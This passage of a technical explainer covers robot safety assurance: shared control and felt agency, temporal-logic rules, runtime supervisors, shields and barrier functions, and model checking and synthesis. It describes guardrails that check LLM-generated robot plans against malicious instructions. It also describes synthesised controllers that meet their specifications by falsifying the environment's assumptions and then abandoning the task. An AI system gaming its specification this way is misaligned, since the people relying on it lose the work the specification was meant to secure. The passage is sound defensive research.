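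This recovery also requires the worker's real goal to be on the robot's list. If the worker wants to move the tray, which is not on the list, the robot may assign a high probability to whichever fruit is nearest the handle.

In an experiment by Genua and colleagues, misdirected help appeared to slow people down and reduce their sense of control. Twenty people used a game controller to take three items out of a crowded container in a set order. One comparison method based its help on the distance to each item and could pull the arm towards the wrong one. People took an average of 24.7 seconds per item with this method, compared with 4.4 seconds with the entropy method, and rated their control at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 5.65. The original paper on the slower method did not specify its control parameters, so Genua and colleagues had to tune them, and a different tuning might have narrowed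 the gap.

### Better performance, less felt control

Even help towards the right goal can make people feel less in control. Collier and colleagues had 24 participants guide a robot arm to an object, with the robot's share of control set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The robot knew which object to pick up. As its share rose, the arm took shorter paths, but participants rated their own control lower. They tended to feel more in control on longer paths (correlation 0.52).

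Path length favours the robot in this experiment because the robot's command always pointed straight at the object. The correlation also accounts for only about 27% of the variation. In some trials with a high weight, the path was close to the shortest possible and the participant still gave a rating above neutral.

Genua and colleagues' results provide a counterexample. In their third method, the researchers gave the robot the target in advance. The person drove the arm until it was near the target, and the robot then finished the movement. The robot's average share was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for the entropy method, and people took 11.2 seconds per item, compared with 4.4. They rated their control at 5.80 with the third method and 5.65 with the entropy method, which was not a significant difference. The study shows that much more automation need not bring a large loss of felt control,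 although a study of 20 people can't prove that the two methods felt the same.

A theory that Collier and colleagues use may explain this difference. It holds that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected. The entropy method adds help as the person's intention becomes clear, so the arm mostly does what they expect. But in Collier's test, the robot's share stayed the same from the first movement on.

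Collier and colleagues suggest monitoring the angle between the person's command and the movement the robot makes. For the crates, this angle is 30 degrees with equal blending, nearly 58 degrees with the agreement rule, and zero with Trautman's model. But the angle would also be large if a robot reached the right fruit by an unexpected path, even if the person was happy with the result.

Some users value doing part of the work themselves. *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy* (Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) cites evidence that fully autonomous robots may discourage people with motor impairments from using the abilities they still have. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries by D.-J. Kim's group. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction was higher with manual control.

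A designer can treat the user's sense of control as a constraint by setting a minimum rating for it and choosing the most efficient help that meets that minimum. A worker emptying crates all day may accept a lower minimum than someone who uses a robot arm to eat. The ratings should come from the people who will use the robot. Collier's participants came from a university research pool, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply directly to people with disabilities.

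Even when users can set the weight themselves with a dial, the designer's default may determine how much control most of them have. In Collier's study, the average weight was at or near 0.5, the dial's starting position, in 54% of trials, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't change the setting during the task.

People can also feel in control without being able to change what the robot does. To test whether they can change it, a designer can ask them to switch from the pear to the lime halfway through a movement and measure how long the arm takes to follow.

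## Writing rules and building the layer that enforces them

A designer may want a robot to refuse some movements no matter what commands them. For example, a care robot shouldn't pull a sleeve over an arm it can no longer see, whether the command came from its own planner, a nurse's joystick or a mixture of the two. To enforce such limits, the designer needs rules precise enough for a machine to check and a runtime supervisor that applies them while the robot works.

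### Three rules for a care robot

Temporal logic describes whole runs of a system. A run is a sequence of steps, and at each step a statement such as "the curtains are closed" is either true or false. Linear temporal logic adds operators that relate the steps to each other:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
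| p U q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

For a robot that helps someone get dressed, a designer might write three rules:

G not (arm moving and person out of view)

curtains closed U person dressed

G (person falls → F robot calls for help)

In words, the robot must never move its arm while it can't see the person, must keep the curtains closed until the person is dressed, and must eventually call for help after a fall. These three rules are examples of prohibition, sequencing and obligation, which *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists as the main uses of temporal logic in checking long plans.

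The table shows a morning that ends well but breaks two of the rules.

| Step | Curtains | Person dressed | Arm moving | Person in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Closed | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Open | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Open | Yes | No | Yes |

This morning fully satisfies a purpose that depends only on step 4. But it breaks the "never" rule at step 2, when the arm moved with the person out of view. It also breaks the "until" rule at step 3, because the curtains opened too early. A rule of this kind could also have set the order of steps for the apple-sorting robot.

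The "eventually" rule creates an obligation only after a certain event. If the designer instead made "the robot has called for help" a desirable end state, the robot would have a reason to call every day.

The formula with U also requires the person to get dressed at some point, so someone who stays in bed all day breaks it. A variant called "weak until" drops that requirement. F sets no deadline. However long the robot has waited, it could still call at the next step, so a supervisor can never catch it breaking the rule. With a deadline, such as four minutes, the supervisor can detect the failure once the time has passed.

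### From structured English to formulas

Few nurses or safety engineers write temporal logic. FRET, an open-source tool that *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes, came from NASA's Ames Research Center and lets people write requirements in restricted English, which it turns into formulas. A requirement has up to seven fields: the mode in which it applies, a condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", a probability, a timing and a response. For example:

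Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) applied FRET to 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a dressing robot. Some contained several obligations and others were duplicates, which left 117 distinct requirements. Of these, 44 used "immediately", 38 used "before" and only one used "never".

FRET made the researchers replace vague words with numbers. "In a timely manner" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement, and a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. FRET can't check whether these numbers are right. They came from an expert who had run dressing experiments and who spent about ten hours with the team settling such questions.

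The formulas can also be weaker than the English suggests. For the requirement above, FRET produced

G ((not lost and X lost) → X stopped) and (lost → stopped)

where X means "at the next step". The formula applies only at the step where the robot loses track of the person. A robot that stopped for one step and then moved again, still unable to see the person, would satisfy it. Writing "whenever" in place of "upon" gives G (lost → stopped), which keeps the robot still until it finds the person again.

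"Before" can cause a similar problem. One requirement allows the robot to report that dressing is complete only after it has dressed the person correctly. Its formula applies only until the first correct dressing, so in a week-long run, the robot could dress the person correctly on Monday and make false reports from Tuesday on without violating the formula. A designer can avoid this by using the mode field to limit the requirement to a single dressing session.

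"Immediately" means at the same logical step, and as Chakraborty and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that the physical robot reacts without delay.

FRET also checks whether any robot could satisfy a set of requirements together. It found a conflict between two of them. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately if the command was ambiguous or risky. The other required the robot, if the room was noisy, to use several kinds of input, such as speech and gesture, before confirming. The robot can't do both when it gets an ambiguous command in a noisy room. The researchers proposed a rewrite but did not report whether it removed every conflict. The check also showed that many requirements left the robot's starting condition unclear.

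FRET doesn't support first-order temporal logic, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025). A designer therefore can't directly write "for every person in the room" and has to name each person or use a summary such as "nearest person".

### Rules with exceptions

Many rules about how to treat people have exceptions. In the SLEEC approach (named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms), ethicists, lawyers, users and engineers agree on what the robot should do when a particular event happens, then write the exceptions into the rule as "unless" clauses. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. Under a further clause, the robot still opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

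When several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses this order in a rule for a robot that supervises exercise sessions. If a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them to continue, and if it has already done that, it asks what they would like. If the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The order sets priorities without weights, but whoever writes the rule has to get it right. If the clauses were reversed, the robot would encourage a patient who had stopped early because of pain, rather than alert a nurse.

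De Sanctis and colleagues also built a layer that applies nine such rules while the robot runs. In 750 randomly generated situations, the layer always chose the expected response, taking 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. The researchers supplied facts such as "the user is in pain" directly, so the test didn't measure how often a robot would detect pain correctly. The average delay is harmless when the robot is deciding about curtains, but a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 7.6 centimetres in that time, so rules about collisions need a faster layer.

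### How a machine finds conflicts

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for a home-care robot, each of which seems sensible on its own.

| Event | Required response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

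If someone falls and refuses help, the robot must not call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call within two minutes. It cannot obey both rules if the alarm goes off at minute 1, because it would have to call by minute 3. An alarm at minute 3 would cause no conflict, because the robot could call between minutes 4 and 5.

A tool can find such cases by comparing time windows. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) translate every rule into logic and have a solver search for a situation in which one rule requires an action but other rules forbid it throughout the time allowed. If the solver finds one, the tool displays the sequence of events and highlights the clauses responsible, so that a lawyer or a carer can see why the rules conflict.

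In a test on 233 rules from nine projects, including the home-care robot and a dressing robot, the method took less than a minute per project and found 20 conflicts of this kind, although the rules' writers had already met to review them by hand. It also found 38 cases where the rules failed to prevent something the stakeholders had listed as a concern. The conflicts it reports are real, but it doesn't cover one class of conflict, so a clean result doesn't prove there are none.

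An unconscious person can't assent, so the fall rule also forbids the robot to call for help for the person who needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues make the exception apply only if the person is responsive, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer.

To remove the conflict with the smoke alarm, they suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. The robot can then always meet the two-minute deadline, but it may have to wait up to a minute to call during a fire. When there is no fire, it can call against the person's wishes once the minute is over. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would avoid both problems. A machine can find the conflict, but someone has to decide how much a refusal should count in order to choose between repairs.

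### A small supervisor over a large robot

Engineers usually can't prove that a modern robot's whole control system obeys a rule, because the system includes learned perception and route planning with thousands of possible situations. A common solution is to leave the system unverified and put a much smaller component between it and the motors. This component monitors the robot and switches to a fallback when the robot is at risk of breaking a rule. *GARV* (2026) describes one example, SOTER, which switches from a high-performance controller to a verified safety controller.

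Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built such a system for inspecting nuclear sites. It uses ROS, the Robot Operating System, which lets the separate programs in a robot exchange messages. Standard ROS navigation software drives a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini between inspection points. The supervisor reads distances from the robot's laser scanner and has a single rule, which is to stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A third program, the orchestrator, receives the navigation software's speed commands and passes them on unchanged unless the supervisor requests a stop, in which case it replaces them with zero.

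The researchers wrote the requirement in FRET and verified two parts of the system. A model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a program, showed that the supervisor satisfies

G (too close → F stopped)

The formula uses "eventually" in place of "immediately" because the model checker couldn't handle explicit time. Its two statements also refer to the supervisor's beliefs. The supervisor's program records the belief "stopped" straight after sending the stop command, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed.

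A proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, shows that the orchestrator sends only zero speed after a stop request and otherwise changes nothing. The proof covers a Dafny model of the orchestrator's logic, but the robot ran a Python version.

In simulation, the robot had to visit three points in a nuclear waste store and return. The supervisor stopped the robot so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software to keep it away from the walls. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, they shifted obstacles from their mapped positions and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit. These trials show that the parts work together, but the supervisor and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser scanner, so one hardware fault could disable both. The researchers intend to separate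 them in the final design.

Benjumea and colleagues warn that stopping doesn't guarantee safety, since the robot may stop next to a hazard. A robot in a nuclear store could stop beside a radiation source, and a care robot could block a doorway during a fire. They suggest a supervisor that could guide the robot back to a door, but this would be much harder to verify than one that only stops it.

A full stop can also trap the robot. The orchestrator replaces every speed command, including one that would move the robot away from the obstacle. In the system as described, a robot that stops 4 centimetres from a wall stays there until someone intervenes.

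### Shields for discrete choices

A supervisor can often do better by blocking only the dangerous options. When a robot chooses among a limited set of actions, such a supervisor is called a shield. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (cited in *LogicGuard*, 2025).

A shield has to check further ahead than the next state. Suppose a care robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and it uses one unit of charge for each step along a corridor or each turn spent waiting. With 6 units left and the charger 4 steps away, the robot can safely take another step outwards, which leaves it with 5 units and 5 steps to go. If it takes one more, it will have 4 units and 6 steps to go. A check on the next state alone would allow that step because the robot would still have charge, but it would no longer have enough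 to get back.

The designer therefore computes a safe set. A state belongs to it if the rule holds there and the robot has at least one action whose possible results all lie in the safe set. To find the set, a program starts with every state that obeys the rule, removes those with no such action, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the corridor, the remaining states are those with at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger. The shield then blocks any action that could lead outside the set. When the robot has 5 units of charge and is 5 steps from the charger, the shield blocks both going further and waiting, so the robot has to turn back.

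If a closed door might force a detour that uses 2 extra units, the robot must keep 2 extra units in reserve whenever that door is on its way home, even on days when the door is open. A shield therefore becomes more restrictive the less the designer knows about the surroundings. The number of states also grows quickly with each new quantity the shield has to track.

### Barrier functions for motion

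A robot's speed and position change continuously, so designers often use a control barrier function instead. Benjumea and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada as an example of this approach. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and requires that

dh/dt ≥ −r × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and r is a positive number. The robot may approach the edge of the safe region, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

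If a robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a person, h is d − 1, where d is the distance in metres. The closing speed is the rate at which d shrinks, so the condition becomes

closing speed ≤ r × (d − 1)

With r = 0.5 per second, the limit is 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre per second from 3 metres away, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 metres per second from 1.5 metres. At 1 metre it is zero. A robot that always moves at the limit, starting from 3 metres, is at a distance of

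1 + 2 × exp(−0.5t)

after t seconds, which never falls to 1 metre. It takes about 7.4 seconds to come within 5 centimetres of the limit.

The supervisor applies the condition by choosing the allowed command closest to the one it receives, usually by solving a small optimisation problem many times a second. If the planner sends a command to move at 0.8 metres per second straight towards the person from 1.5 metres away, the supervisor reduces the speed to 0.25 metres per second. Commands to move sideways or back away go through unchanged, so this robot doesn't get stuck as the Safe-ROS robot could.

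The closing speed also includes the person's movement. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, the robot must retreat at 0.55 metres per second, which it can't do if there is a wall directly behind it.

### Why braking delay breaks the guarantee

This guarantee assumes that the robot changes speed as soon as it is commanded to. A robot carrying hot soup might take 0.5 seconds to respond and then brake at no more than 0.3 metres per second squared. At 3 metres from a person who is standing still, the barrier condition allows it to move at 1 metre per second. If the supervisor orders it to slow down at once, it still travels 0.5 metres before the brakes act and another 1² / (2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.67 metres while braking. It stops 0.83 metres from the person, which is closer than the limit allows. At 5 metres the condition allows 2 metres per second, and a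 robot starting at that speed would hit the person at about 1.3 metres per second, even with an immediate order to slow down.

To repair this, the designer can require enough room to stop. If v is the robot's speed, the condition is

0.5v + v² / (2 × 0.3) ≤ d − 1

| Distance from the person | Limit without braking delay | Limit with delay and braking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.96 m/s |
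| 2 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.64 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The simple limit was too high at a distance and lower than necessary close up. Like the safe set of a shield, the new condition allows the robot to enter a state only if it can still stop in time from there.

The numbers have to be measured on the real robot, carrying its heaviest load on its most slippery floor. The same applies to the 5-centimetre rule in Safe-ROS. With no delay and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a robot can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving slower than about 0.45 metres per second. Braking rules also cannot prevent a person from walking into a stopped robot.

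### Checking a language model's plans

When a language model plans a robot's actions, it may produce a dangerous plan by mistake or because a malicious user asked for one. A barrier function that keeps the robot from running into people won't stop it from parking in front of a fire exit. Several systems therefore check the plan against written rules. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes the Safety Chip, which checks each action as the model proposes it and removes those that would break a rule written in temporal logic. GARV also checks the routes between actions, since a plan to visit the kitchen and then the bedroom may take the robot through a room it must stay out of. It returns either a certificate that the plan follows the rules, valid for its model of the building, or a route that breaks a rule.

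These systems need someone to write rules that suit the place. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses a second language model to write them. This model receives general rules and a map of the robot's surroundings, but never the user's instructions, so that a malicious user can't influence it. It might turn "don't block exits" into "never park in the hall" if the map shows a fire door there. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against these rules step by step. The robot carries out the plan if it obeys the rules, and otherwise follows a different plan that does.

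In tests with malicious instructions, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without impairing its performance on safe plans. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the resulting plan always obeys the rules the second model wrote. If that model overlooks the fire door, the proof still holds, but the robot can block the exit. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, one case study found that GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unresolved whether those models had the right meaning.

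*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks a command before planning begins. A language model lists possible hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person being served, along with missing information, such as what is in a bottle. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template written by people, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask a person. An authorised command comes with a contract that specifies which conditions must hold throughout, which to check before particular actions, and which make the robot halt.

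The evaluation compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, SELP, and two language models used alone. SELP has a language model write several candidate formulas and vote on them. The benchmark included 83 safe commands and 100 unsafe ones.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 of 83 | 0 of 100 |
| SELP | 71 of 83 | 26 of 100 |
| RoboGuard | 62 of 83 | 39 of 100 |
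| GPT-4o alone | 43 of 83 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 of 83 | 0 of 100 |

RoboGuard did far worse here than in its developers' tests, probably because many of the hazards came from missing information or later consequences, which its rules didn't cover. SafeGate's developers wrote this benchmark, so SafeGate may do worse on someone else's. Zero failures in 100 commands is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. In another simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 commands, but all 30 were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well.

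SafeGate was weaker at recognising when to ask a person. It asked about only 28% of the benchmark's ambiguous commands, for which asking was the right response, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. Newer models may need less help from the surrounding structure.

### What a supervisor costs in autonomy

Designers have to measure how much harmless behaviour a supervisor prevents, because one that blocks everything is perfectly safe but useless. SafeGate blocked 6 of the 83 safe commands, or about 7%. In a home, nearly all commands are safe. If 10 in every 1,000 are unsafe, SafeGate would stop those 10 and about 72 harmless ones, so almost nine in ten of its interventions would be unnecessary. At its rate in the same test, RoboGuard would stop about 250 harmless commands. People who keep getting needless refusals are likely to look for a way to switch the supervisor off.

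The form of the intervention matters too. Four of SafeGate's six mistakes on safe commands were questions to the user, which took a few seconds, and two were refusals. A barrier function may be even less disruptive, since it often just slows the robot down.

Designers can reduce unnecessary interventions by dropping the rules that cause the most. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a system by Gokhale and colleagues that learns new rules from a robot's mistakes and removes rules that trigger too often. Removing a safety rule for that reason is risky. The stop rule in Safe-ROS triggered often because the navigation software kept driving too close to walls, and the right response was to fix the navigation. Before removing a rule, a designer should count how many of a sample of its interventions prevented harm.

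The supervisor may also overrule a person. The 1-metre rule is reasonable when a care robot is crossing a room, but it would stop the robot from handing someone a cup, even if they clearly asked for it. A robot that helps someone dress has to touch them. The designer can give such tasks a separate mode that limits speed and contact force instead of distance.

Other cases depend on whom the rule protects. If a rule protects only the person giving the order, there is a good argument for letting them waive it, as the home-care robot does when a conscious person refuses an emergency call. That argument doesn't extend to a rule that protects a neighbour from a fire. It is also weaker if the person may not understand the risk, and the home-care robot's intended users include people with mild cognitive impairments. The robot can't settle such questions in the moment, so the people who write the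 rules have to decide in advance which rules a user may set aside, which a carer may, and which nobody may. Calinescu and colleagues keep the rules separate from the rest of the robot's software, so people can revise or temporarily override them without retraining the robot.

People also need a way to take control after the supervisor has acted. Once SafeGate detects a violation, it halts the robot and rejects every later action so the planner can't override it. If a dressing robot halts with a sleeve in its gripper and the person's arm in the sleeve, someone must be able to open the gripper by hand.

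## Proving properties of the robot's decision-making

A runtime supervisor can slow a robot down near a person, but it may not detect that the robot has started a task after being told to stop. That kind of fault lies in the program that chooses tasks. Before the robot starts work, a designer can often check every situation the program could get into, because it chooses among a limited number of options.

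### Checking every state of a small component

Model checking tests automatically whether every possible run of a finite model obeys a rule. Suppose a shop owner wants this rule for a fruit robot: if the person says stop, no new task begins until the person releases the robot. In temporal logic this is

G (stop → (no new task begins W release))

where W is the "weak until", so the robot may stay on hold forever.

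The robot's decision component records three yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is working, whether a task is waiting, and whether the robot is on hold. That gives 2³ = 8 states. The designer writes that the robot refuses new requests while on hold, holds at most one waiting task, and starts that task whenever it isn't working. Five kinds of event can change the state: the robot accepts, starts or finishes a task, or the person says stop or releases it. A program can list every change these rules allow. There are 16, and one of them breaks the owner's rule. The checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that leads to the fault:

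| Event | Working | Task waiting | On hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is idle | No | No | No |
| Worker asks for the limes to be sorted | No | Yes | No |
| Worker says stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot starts sorting the limes | Yes | No | Yes |

The designer blocked new requests during a hold but forgot about a request the robot had already accepted. A tester who said stop and then asked for more work would have missed this fault, because the robot would have correctly refused. The designer fixes it by making the robot also check for a hold before starting a task. This leaves 15 possible changes, none of which starts a task during a hold, so the rule is true of every run, however long.

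A robot that never works also obeys this rule, so the designer should check that a waiting task eventually starts. The checker rejects this property even for the corrected component, because the worker might say stop and never release the robot. The robot is behaving correctly in that case, and the property is too strong. The property holds if the designer assumes that every task ends and that the worker eventually releases the robot for good.

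*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how model checkers generally check such rules. The checker translates the rule's negation into a small state machine that accepts only runs that break the rule, combines this machine with the model, and searches for a run that both allow. For an "eventually" rule, the counterexample ends in a loop, such as an endless hold.

The method's main limit is the number of states, which can double with each extra yes-or-no fact. A component with 30 such facts may therefore have over a billion states.

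### Isolating the decisions in a rational agent

A robot has too many states to list because its position, speed and battery charge vary continuously. Engineers can model the whole robot as a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete steps with equations of motion. But in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out that these models scale poorly as decisions become more complicated. They instead put the decisions in a separate program, called a rational agent, and verify that program's choices.

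A rational agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "thruster broken", and a plan specifies what to do when the agent has certain goals and beliefs. Another component turns sensor readings, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs. Because the beliefs and goals are explicit, an investigator can see after an accident what information the agent had and what it was trying to achieve.

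The group's model checker, AJPF, runs the agent's actual code, so the results don't depend on the accuracy of a simplified copy. The designer lists the perceptions the agent might receive, and the checker tries every combination, including unlikely ones. For a cruise-control agent, these included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time.

Their main case was an agent that moved a satellite to its place in a formation. The satellite had thrusters in three directions (x, y and z), each with a spare fuel line. The table gives three of the properties they verified on a laptop.

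| Possible failures | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | If planning and movement succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding the middle position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The x thruster | The same, if changing the fuel line always repairs the thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of the three thrusters | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

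The last property is weaker than the one above it because a broken thruster is enough to satisfy it. When the researchers tried to include all three thrusters in the stronger property, the model became too large to build in a reasonable time.

The researchers had already tested the agent in simulation and on physical test satellites, but model checking still revealed situations the agent had no plan for. In one, a thruster reported a fault again after the agent had repaired it. In another, the agent learned of a broken thruster after aborting the manoeuvre. Such cases are easy to miss in testing because they depend on the exact order of events.

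Kamali, Dennis and colleagues used the same approach for switching between human and automatic control in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016). In a platoon, a professional drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. A driver who wants to join changes lane by hand, and the vehicle then takes over the speed and steering. They verified that the agent never turns on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front. When a vehicle leaves the platoon, its agent never turns off automatic control until the leader confirms, and the leader does so only once the gap has widened.

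These checks took about 12 hours. AJPF also couldn't handle time, so the researchers built a separate timed model of a leader and three followers that left out the agents' internal reasoning. Checking it took under 3 seconds and showed, for example, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds if each step takes as long as the engineers estimated. When the researchers added procedures for communication delays to the agent, AJPF could no longer verify any property.

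The approach is still in use. Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to verify the supervisor of their nuclear inspection robot. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the approach partly because the check takes place beforehand and doesn't slow the robot down.

### What the proof covers

These results prove that, given its beliefs, the agent makes the choices the property requires. They don't prove that its beliefs are true. For the fruit robot, the verified rule would be

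G (agent believes the person said stop → (no new task begins W agent believes the person released it))

The agent can start a task too soon without contradicting the proof. If a noisy fan drowns out the word "stop", the agent never forms the belief that it was told to stop and may start another task. It may also start too soon if its speech recogniser mistakes a voice on the radio for a release command.

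Dennis and colleagues show that a proof about a robot's beliefs supports conclusions about the world only under added assumptions. In a simplified rescue task, a robot searched a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. The researchers verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that it will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time.

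Other methods can sometimes justify such assumptions. For the cruise-control agent, another group had proved that cars keeping a certain distance won't collide. Dennis and colleagues verified that their agent accelerates only when it believes it is at a safe distance, even if the driver asks it to accelerate. Together, the two results rule out collisions caused by the agent's choices, provided the car measures distances and speeds correctly and responds as the equations predict.

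### Building a controller from the specification

In synthesis, a computer builds a controller from a specification, instead of a designer writing the controller and then checking it. Synthesis treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the controller chooses how to respond. A specification is realizable if some controller can meet its guarantees whatever the environment does, as long as the environment satisfies the specification's assumptions. If so, the synthesis program produces such a controller.

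For temporal logic in general, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Roboticists therefore often use a restricted form called GR(1):

(starting conditions, rules and recurring events assumed of the environment) → (starting conditions, rules and recurring events guaranteed by the controller)

In the fruit robot's specification, the worker is part of the environment and may say stop at any moment, which puts the robot on hold until the worker releases it. The controller must guarantee that the robot starts no task during a hold and that it keeps finishing tasks. No controller can guarantee both if the worker never releases the robot, so the designer adds the assumption that every hold eventually ends.

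Alternatively, the controller can ask a human operator for help when it may be unable to keep its guarantees. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a method by Li and colleagues for systems such as autopilots. The designer first computes a strategy that a hostile environment could use to force a failure. While running, the controller compares events with this strategy and alerts the operator at least a set number of steps before a possible failure. It doesn't alert the operator if the environment departs from the strategy.

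### When a controller meets its specification but fails at the task

Suppose the fruit robot's specification also states that the worker releases the robot only after it announces "standing by". A controller could then stay silent after every stop. The worker would never release it, so the assumption that every hold ends would be false. Since the controller has to keep finishing tasks only if the assumptions are true, it could do nothing forever and still meet its specification.

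Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found this kind of failure in robot controllers they had synthesised. They call the controllers supervisors, but these programs choose the robot's actions rather than blocking commands from another program. In one simulation, a robot had to take butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. Any action could fail, so the researchers added an assumption meant to express that repeated attempts eventually succeed. The controller kept a flag for each action that had started but not yet succeeded.

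One synthesised controller could stop driving even though the flag for driving stayed on. This made the assumption false, because an action that the robot never attempts can't succeed, so the controller no longer had to complete the delivery. It entered a three-state loop with no exit, in which it kept trying to put an item down. The robot therefore abandoned the delivery even though the specification was realizable and the controller met it.

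Conner and colleagues propose auditing each controller after synthesis. Their program explores every state the controller can reach and checks for dead ends, loops from which no path leads to the goal, and breaches of the rules that link actions to outcomes. If it confirms a defect, the software does not turn the controller into a program for the robot. The audit's running time grows only in proportion to the controller's size, and the largest controller they built had 677 states. The audit would also catch the silent fruit robot's failure, because no path leads from its endless hold to a finished task.

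They can also check, before synthesis, whether a specification lets a controller force the assumptions to fail. They treat a positive result only as a warning, since a controller built from such a specification may still behave well.

The wording of the specification made a large difference. The researchers compared several versions on a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, the delivery robot and a quadcopter. The only version that produced usable controllers in every comparison had no flags and required the controller to repeatedly either reach its goal or encounter a failed action. This guarantees that the robot reaches its goal if failures eventually stop. But if the gripper keeps failing, the controller can retry forever and still meet the specification.

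Passing the audit doesn't guarantee success either. A controller passes if every loop has a path to the goal, even if events never lead the robot along it. The result also depends on what the designer counts as the goal. For the quadcopter, the goal was to end the mission in either "finished" or "failed", so passing the audit did not show that the mission could succeed.

### Uncertain people and sensors

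The models so far include whether a worker says stop and whether the robot hears it, but not how likely either event is. Probabilistic model checking assigns probabilities to such events and calculates how likely a run is to break a rule. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews 25 years of its use. The usual models are Markov chains, in which every step is random, and Markov decision processes (MDPs), which also include choices.

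Suppose the fruit robot registers a spoken "stop" 90% of the time. After each missed order, there is a 30% chance that it starts a new task before the worker can repeat the order. If the worker keeps repeating it, the probability p that a new task begins before the robot registers the order satisfies

p = 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7p)

so p is about 3.2%. The table also covers a noisy shop, where the robot registers only 60% of orders, and workers who sometimes give up. If the worker gives up, the new task is certain to begin.

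| Worker's response to a missed order | Quiet shop | Noisy shop |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats it | 3.2% | 16.7% |
| Repeats it 80% of the time | 4.7% | 22.7% |
| Never repeats it | 10% | 40% |

If the designer doesn't know how soon the next task will start, the checker can treat the timing as a choice and report the worst case. In the quiet shop that is 10%, because the task may start right after the first missed order. All these figures assume that each order has the same chance of being heard. If a fan drowns out the first order, it will probably drown out the second too, so the true risk for a worker who keeps repeating the order will be higher.

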